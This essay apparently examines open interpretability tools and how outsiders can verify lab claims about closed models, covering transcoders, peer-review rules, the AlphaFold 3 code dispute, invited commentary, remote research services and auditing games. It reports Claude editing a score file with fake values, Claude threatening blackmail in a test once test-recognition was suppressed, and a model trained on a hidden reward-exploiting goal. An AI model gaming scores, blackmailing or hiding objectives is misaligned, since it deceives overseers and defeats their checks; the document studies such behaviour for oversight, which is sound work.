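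### From circuit-tracer to cross-layer transcoders

When the circuit-tracer library came out in May 2025, Gemma users had only per-layer transcoders, not the cross-layer kind that Anthropic had used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other organisations provided cross-layer transcoders for Gemma over several later releases.

By August 2025, according to Lin, four teams had divided up the work of developing, training and comparing eleven types of transcoder. Lin thinks the work would have been burdensome and slower for a single team. The collaboration released cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. A new version of circuit-tracer used less memory and could load these transcoders, and EleutherAI published a training library for people with few processors.

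Participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme also trained per-layer transcoders for Qwen3 4B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Researchers could use these to compare the steps in a graph with the steps the model wrote down. But at first, Neuronpedia accepted only 64 tokens for this model, too few for most written reasoning, and did not let visitors change its features. Transcoders for larger models followed.

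The first Gemma graphs needed Google DeepMind's existing transcoders, and the cross-layer versions needed Anthropic's published method. Publishing the Haiku transcoder would have contributed little, since it does not fit any other model.

### Where the ready-made tools are

Researchers tend to choose models that already have tools. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) wanted to change a model's behaviour using directions derived from a few words. He chose Qwen3-1.7B, which had a published lens and fitted on his laptop. His main comparison, a direction that makes the model answer in capital letters, came from another public collection. The method worked for simple behaviours such as answering in capitals but was unreliable for those that a few words cannot capture. He could not test whether a larger model would do better.

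Something similar happened with natural language autoencoders. Anthropic's released pairs started at 7 billion parameters, and Lin and Chanin announced a pair by Andy Xu for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The smaller pair let people try the method with less compute, but it provided no new evidence about larger models.

Findings are easier to connect when researchers study the same few models. Gemma 2 2B, for example, appears in studies of attribution graphs, of how reliably features respond, and of how much text a dictionary needs. But researchers can also mistake a peculiarity of a small model for a general fact. Anyone who had tested the R-lens only on the smallest models would have concluded that it was no better than the lens it was meant to improve.

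Researchers have studied very large open-weight models. Blank and colleagues published lenses for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Nanda's team computed one for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Llama 3.1 405B. Transcoders are available for much smaller models, and the largest on circuit-tracer's list has 27 billion parameters. Scale is therefore less of a barrier for lenses and injections, which need little or no training, than for dictionaries such as transcoders, which have to be trained on a great many activations.

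Large models are still expensive to run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses only 13 billion parameters on each token, but which ones it uses changes from token to token, so all 284 billion have to be available. That takes 284 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, or 142 at half a byte. Makwana's model needs about 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If other researchers have a lens for the larger model, they don't have to fit one, but they still have to pay to run the model.

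Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that is right, computing costs and the supply of ready-made tools better explain why so much interpretability research uses models with only a few billion parameters, since capable open models are no longer lacking. A short lag also makes failed replications more informative, provided that researchers use the strongest open models, because they can less plausibly blame a failure on the open model being too weak.

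However, an open model that scores as well as Claude does not let outsiders study all the same questions. It was trained differently, and its weights contain no record of what happened in Anthropic's reinforcement learning or of how Claude behaves with real customers. Only Anthropic can study those matters, no matter how good open models become.

Outsiders can, however, use OLMo to study some questions about training, because its developer also releases unfinished versions. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* uses 24 of these versions from three stages of training. Computing full matrices for every version would take a lot of work, so the project follows 32 fixed random directions through layer 20 instead of the 4,096 a full matrix would need. This is enough to see when the lens stops changing, but not to read words from it. The project's creator knew of no earlier lenses for any model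 at different points in training.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

A tool's release is rarely the only thing encouraging people to use it. The newsletter in which Lin announced the cross-layer transcoders also linked to a video course on attribution graphs and advertised a fellowship with Neel Nanda. The fellowship offered a stipend and help with housing, and was open to people with no research experience. If someone saw the newsletter, took the fellowship and published a study of Gemma, the transcoders would be only one of several reasons for that study.

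The same people also often work on both releases and the research that follows them. Mateusz Piotrowski helped write circuit-tracer as an Anthropic fellow and co-wrote *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Ayonrinde co-wrote *SAEBench* before he led the J++ project. Nanda's team, which included Blank, had an advance draft of the workspace paper. Personal contact may have contributed as much to the R-lens and the J++ lens as the public files did, but it is much harder to trace.

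Money and publicity also affect which topics researchers choose. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that tens of millions of dollars flowed into the field after the early successes with dictionaries. It then describes disappointment in 2024 and 2025, when teams mapping the same model got different results and the maps generally failed to beat simpler methods. Some of the work on released dictionaries would probably have attracted funding no matter which laboratory had supplied them.

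AI agents became useful for this kind of research at about the same time. Bakouch, whose agent ran his experiments on open models, writes that he would never have had the time to do them himself. He also had a computing cluster, and neither it nor the agent came with Anthropic's release.

A release's effect can be judged by how hard it would have been to do without. The Jacobian lens has a short formula, and an agent rebuilt it from the paper, so Blank and colleagues could probably have developed the R-lens even if Anthropic had not released its code. The release saved them time and gave everyone the same starting point. Makwana had more to gain from a finished lens, and *REVEAL* was designed around having one. Gemma Scope would have been even harder to do without, because most of the groups that used its dictionaries could not have paid to train them.

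Anthropic published the method for attribution graphs in March 2025 and the code in May. If outside work had surged only after May, that would suggest the code release was the cause. But EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions, and Anthropic helped other organisations implement the method, so even the groups that did not rely on the released library may have received help that the public did not.

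## Who can check a result when only the laboratory holds the model?

In one test from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the file containing the score instead. Anthropic reports that the Jacobian lens showed "realistic" during the sentence in which the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" while it typed the false values. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the fake data look plausible.

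Anyone who reads this account can ask whether "realistic" has a more innocent explanation. But someone has to run the lens on Claude to find out how often it shows "manipulation" when a model edits a score file with permission. People who might check such a claim include conference reviewers, invited experts, users of a demonstration or remote service, and evaluators inside the company. These people see very different amounts of the evidence, and the laboratory chooses some of the checkers itself.

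### Publication rules

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist about their methods and encourages them to submit code. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026), a study of two open-weight models, includes the completed checklist and the conference's guidelines. Under the guidelines, reviewers cannot reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. But every submission must offer a reasonable way to reproduce its results. Authors who study a closed model may limit access to it, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

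A study of Claude could satisfy the guidelines without letting readers check its main claim. The guidelines accept detailed instructions or access to a hosted model as possible ways to make a result reproducible. Anthropic publishes fairly detailed instructions, and anyone can register to use Claude, so a reader can apply the method to Gemma or test what Claude writes. But the reader cannot find out whether a particular feature was active inside Claude. The guidelines are much more useful for claims about a model's answers than for claims about its internal features.

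Other items on the checklist would be harder for a laboratory to satisfy. For instance, NeurIPS asks how much computing power each experiment took, and a company that hides its model's size may not want to answer.

If submitted code will not run elsewhere, authors must explain why. NeurIPS accepts that some code depends on special hardware or closed software, as long as the closed software does not contain the algorithm the paper presents as its contribution. By that standard, Anthropic could leave out the internal system that loads Claude across many processors, but not the code that computes an attribution graph. Reviewers must keep submitted code confidential, so a laboratory could show them programs it does not want to publish. The upload limit of 100 megabytes is plenty for code, but even the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take up about 34 gigabytes at the width assumed earlier.

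NeurIPS, rather than the laboratory, assigns the reviewers, and it excludes anyone who shares an employer with the authors or has recently co-written research with them. This independence is the main strength of peer review. Reviewers can notice a missing control, a weak comparison or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. But without the model, they cannot tell whether a reported 48% should have been 30%, unless the mistake is visible in the code or the figures.

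NeurIPS also gives researchers some credit for checking other people's work. In 2026, it let authors put forward reproducibility papers that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* had accepted. An outsider writing one about a Claude study would have to replicate the study on another model.

Anthropic publishes its main interpretability papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. This lets the team publish as soon as it is ready, with interactive graphs and often at far greater length than the nine pages NeurIPS allows for main text. But no outside editor decides what the team must disclose, and nobody outside the company can require another experiment before publication.

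The Claude 3 Sonnet paper by Templeton and colleagues appeared on a preprint server in May 2026, after Anthropic had retired the model. This put a copy in a public archive that Anthropic does not control, but it added no check on the results, because preprint servers screen submissions without refereeing them.

### What happened with AlphaFold 3

A dispute in biology shows how much a journal's rules can matter. In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules that interact with them. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2, and other scientists had adapted it for tasks such as designing new proteins. For AlphaFold 3, it offered only a web server for non-commercial use.

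Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) describes a letter to the journal about its AlphaFold 3 paper from scientists who "were disappointed with the lack of code, or even executables" (programs that can be run without access to the source code). They objected partly because testing a model thoroughly can take thousands of predictions, and the AlphaFold 3 server was not suited to that. More than 1,000 scientists signed, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. One of the letter's authors had reportedly reviewed the paper for *Nature*, and the GGR Newsletter repeats an allegation that he asked for the code several times during the review without receiving it. If so, at least one reviewer had to judge the paper without running the model.

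*Nature* defended its decision in an editorial, arguing that publishing peer-reviewed research from private companies helps to spread knowledge and make verification possible. It also pointed out that its policy lets editors decide whether authors must release all their code. ASBMB's opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* replied that it was unclear how anyone could verify the research without the tools, and argued that DeepMind should have posted the paper as a preprint until it was ready to release everything. By this argument, Anthropic's publishing is at least clearly labelled, because readers of the Transformer Circuits Thread have no reason to think that a journal has vouched for the results.

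DeepMind changed its position within days of the protest and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It released the code on 11 November 2024, for non-commercial use only. Scientists had to apply separately for the trained parameters, and Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues to expect approval in two or three days. *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, Human Progress' reprint of *Nature*'s news report, adds that only academics were eligible. DeepMind had originally limited access partly because its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs. The application process let DeepMind protect that commercial interest while giving many scientists the model itself.

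Critics of AlphaFold 3 could appeal to a journal with a policy on code, while critics of a self-published paper can only appeal to the company. AlphaFold 3's central claim was that it predicts structures accurately. Even before DeepMind released the code, anyone with a new experimental structure could test this claim, although slowly, by comparing that structure with the server's prediction. A server that returns Claude's text does not give researchers a similar way to test a claim about Claude's activations.

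### Invited commentary

Anthropic arranged its own review of the workspace paper, inviting three groups of experts to comment and publishing their responses in full. Readers can see who made each objection, whereas conference reviewers are usually anonymous.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026. Anthropic was still revising its report during this time, partly because of their questions, and they put later findings in italics so that readers can tell what Anthropic added.

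Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neuroscientific theory that inspired the paper. In their theory, information enters the workspace abruptly, so a faint image either becomes conscious or does not. In their first draft, they objected that Anthropic had not shown this all-or-nothing entry in Claude. In an analysis added later, Claude's early layers represented both readings of ambiguous evidence, but in later layers its workspace quickly settled on one. They also questioned Anthropic's estimate that the workspace holds about 25 concepts, since human working memory holds only three or four items. Further analysis suggested that many of the 25 overlap in meaning and amount to about six distinct ideas across the layers.

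Some of their suggestions came from tests that psychologists use on people. In one resulting experiment, Claude read about a trip that included croissants and the Louvre. It then had to name the country that the passage implied, or deliberately name a different one. The researchers removed the workspace direction for the implied answer and compared the effects at different depths:

| Where they removed the direction | When Claude had to name the concept | When Claude had to avoid it |
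|---|---|---|
| Early workspace layers | Little change | Failed to avoid it about five times as often |
| Late workspace layers | Less likely to name it | Less likely to name it |

The result is useful because removing the direction has different effects at the two depths. If the removal had simply damaged the model, both tasks would probably have suffered at both depths. Instead, Claude seems to use the early representation to hold back an obvious answer and the late one to produce it.

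A test that outsiders propose in advance is also more convincing than one that researchers choose after exploring their data, because the outsiders cannot know that it will succeed. But the laboratory still decides which suggestions to follow and which results to report. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary (in Dehaene and colleagues) lists four kinds of test from research on people and mentions at least one result from Claude for three of them. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic tried the fourth, which would check whether Claude notices a break in the overall pattern of a sequence.

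In the second commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that Claude has a set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they are not yet convinced that these form a single connected system, as the word "workspace" implies. Anthropic found that the directions the lens identifies have unusually wide effects inside the model. But the lens selects directions by their influence on later words, so it would probably find influential directions even if they had little else in common. Anthropic also found attention heads that copy workspace directions especially well on average, but Butlin and his co-authors point out that each head might copy only part of the workspace.

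Nanda's commentary offers another explanation for one of the safety results. When Anthropic removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", Claude sometimes threatened blackmail in a test scenario where it normally never did, perhaps because it no longer recognised the test. Nanda notes that removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write the word, and Claude may act differently because it hasn't written that the scenario looks fake. He still expects some of the effect to be real, because the unmodified model did not blackmail anyone even when it said nothing about a test. Anthropic could check this by blocking those words in Claude's output without changing its activations.

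These are good objections, and none required access to Claude. The commentators had an early draft and could question the researchers, but none mentions having access to Claude's activations, and Nanda ran his replication on Qwen. They could therefore find weak reasoning and suggest missing experiments, but they probably would not have found a bug in Anthropic's internal code.

Anthropic also chose the commentators, and all three groups were enthusiastic about the paper. Dehaene and Naccache have a professional interest in the theory it supports, and Nanda writes that he already suspected something like the workspace existed. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence than approval from people Anthropic had not selected, though their objections are no less valuable. A laboratory could reduce this problem by asking an independent body to choose the commentators, or by including someone who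 had publicly doubted the approach.

### Demonstrations and remote experiments

Visitors to the Golden Gate Claude demonstration of May 2024 wrote their own prompts, so Anthropic could not have shown them only the conversations that worked. But they saw only text, and a hidden instruction to talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge might have produced similar conversations. Visitors had to take Anthropic's word that it had changed a feature instead.

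A blind test would have been more informative. Anthropic could have offered several versions of the model, each with a different feature turned up, and asked visitors to match them to a list of published labels. Correct matches would have supported the labels but would not have shown how Anthropic produced the changes.

Researchers can do much more through a service that runs their experiments for them. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded project in the United States, runs large open-weight models on its own computers. Researchers use a software library called NNsight to describe an experiment, such as recording an activation at layer 20, adding a vector to it, and letting the model continue. NDIF runs the experiment and sends back the values they requested, so they can study models too large for their own hardware.

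NDIF's models have public weights, so it does not need to keep them secret. Anthropic or OpenAI could offer a similar service for a closed model, but would have to control what it returns to protect the weights. For example, the model's output step multiplies the final normalised activation by the matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$ to score each token, so a user who received enough activations and their scores could solve for $\mathbf{W}_U$.

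Suppose activations have two numbers, and the service returns both the activations and the scores. For one token, the activation $(1, 1)$ gives a score of 5 and $(1, -1)$ gives a score of 1. The token's row in $\mathbf{W}_U$ must then be $(3, 2)$, because $3 + 2 = 5$ and $3 - 2 = 1$. In general, a user who collects $D$ independent activations as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{H}$, and their scores as the columns of $\mathbf{Z}$, can recover the whole matrix:

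$$\mathbf{W}_U = \mathbf{Z}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}$$

If $D$ were 8,192, about 8,192 tokens of text, or roughly 6,000 English words, would be enough. The same calculation works for any other step that only multiplies by a matrix, if the user can see the step's inputs and outputs. Unrestricted access to activations could therefore reveal parts of the weights.

A laboratory can reduce this risk by keeping the raw vectors on its own computers and returning only results, such as the strength of a feature or the accuracy of a probe. A researcher could also train a new dictionary on those computers and leave the file there. The laboratory could limit the number of requests, check who is making them and review unusual ones. These restrictions make some research harder, since people often find mistakes by looking at raw data. But an outsider could still test whether the bridge feature is active on a new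 passage or compare its effect with that of random features.

Users would also need to know which model they were studying. To check, they could send the same prompts to the research service and the public product and compare the answers. Repeated differences would suggest that the models were not the same, though matching answers would not prove that they were identical.

Researchers have been asking for services like this for several years. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager examined what access outside researchers need and proposed research interfaces that offer more than commercial ones. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues proposed combining technical, physical and legal protections. An auditor might connect remotely without being able to copy the weights, work in a secure room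 on the company's premises, or sign a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, data and internal test results, which help auditors decide what to look for.

Companies have argued that such deep access is unnecessary. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. That may often be true of performance, but it is much less plausible for an explanation of why a model gave an answer, since two different internal mechanisms can produce the same text.

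### An auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude to pursue a secret goal and tested whether auditors could find it. To instill this goal, they first taught the model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it made no sense. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It went on to exploit others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of doing whatever reward models score highly.

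Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only exchange text with the model and did not find the goal. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

The game improves on an ordinary audit because the organisers knew the right answer and could tell which teams had succeeded. But it is weak evidence about the value of access. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the text-only team. That team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so it might have succeeded with the data alone, without examining any activations.

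The hidden goal may also have been easier to find than one that develops by accident. In his commentary on the workspace paper, Nanda discusses a test on a model trained to please its reward model. He was very impressed that the lens revealed words related to this motive, because researchers had previously taken a long time to uncover it. But he warns that training a model to have a specific flaw can make it think about that subject all the time.

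Researchers later released an open-weight version of the game, which uses Llama 3.3 70B trained to pursue the same kind of goal. Other teams can repeat the investigation without Anthropic's permission. Organisers could also separate the effects that the original game combined, by giving some teams only the weights, others only the training data, and others only text access. With ten or more teams in each group, a difference between groups would be much harder to attribute to luck. The organisers would have to recruit people who had not read about the original game, because its secret is now public.

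AI agents can also do some of the auditing that humans did in the original game. Anthropic gave an automated auditing agent different interpretability tools and compared how well it did with each. As Nanda reads the results, the Jacobian lens was somewhat better than sparse autoencoders and sometimes about as good as natural language autoencoders, but much worse at explaining why models exploited their scoring systems or switched languages. He cautions that the answers used for grading may not all be correct. An outside organisation could inspect a closed model by running a similar agent on the laboratory's computers and receiving only its findings.

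### Outside evaluators inside laboratories

An evaluator working inside a laboratory could go further than any of these outsiders. With enough permission, they could rerun the original code on the original model, inspect the failed experiments, and add their own controls. This would be a full reproduction, and it could uncover coding errors and selective reporting as well as weak arguments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. However, embedded evaluators would not necessarily be allowed to read a model's activations. They might spend all their time reading internal documents, testing safeguards or studying what the model writes.

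Earlier outside evaluations have relied mostly on text. In 2025, for example, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read some of GPT-5's written reasoning, which ordinary users could not see in full. This helped METR judge whether the model was trying to mislead its evaluators, but did not let it test an explanation based on activations. There appears to be no published case of an outside evaluator rerunning the Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Haiku studies on the original model.

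The edited score file would be a good first case for an embedded evaluator. They could collect every transcript from the audit in which Claude changed a score, add others in which the user had allowed it to enter made-up values, and run the lens on all of them with the labels hidden. If "manipulation" appeared almost as often in the permitted cases, it would be weak evidence about Claude's intentions. The evaluator would also need transcripts of misconduct in which the lens showed nothing suspicious, because Anthropic's published example cannot show how often the method misses misconduct.

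The evaluator should also choose which results to check. Suppose a laboratory has published 50 results and five are wrong. An evaluator who reruns ten at random will include at least one of the wrong ones with probability

$$1 - \frac{\binom{45}{10}}{\binom{50}{10}} \approx 0.69$$

If the laboratory picks the ten, the probability could be zero, even if the laboratory isn't trying to hide anything. Its researchers may suggest the results whose code is easiest to run, which are likely to be the ones they have checked most carefully.

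A laboratory can reasonably remove details from an evaluator's report that would expose its weights or help people evade a monitor. But if it can also block unfavourable conclusions, readers will learn only about the checks that succeeded. The laboratory could address this by agreeing in advance that the evaluator will publish how many results they tried to reproduce and how many they reproduced, even if some details must stay private.
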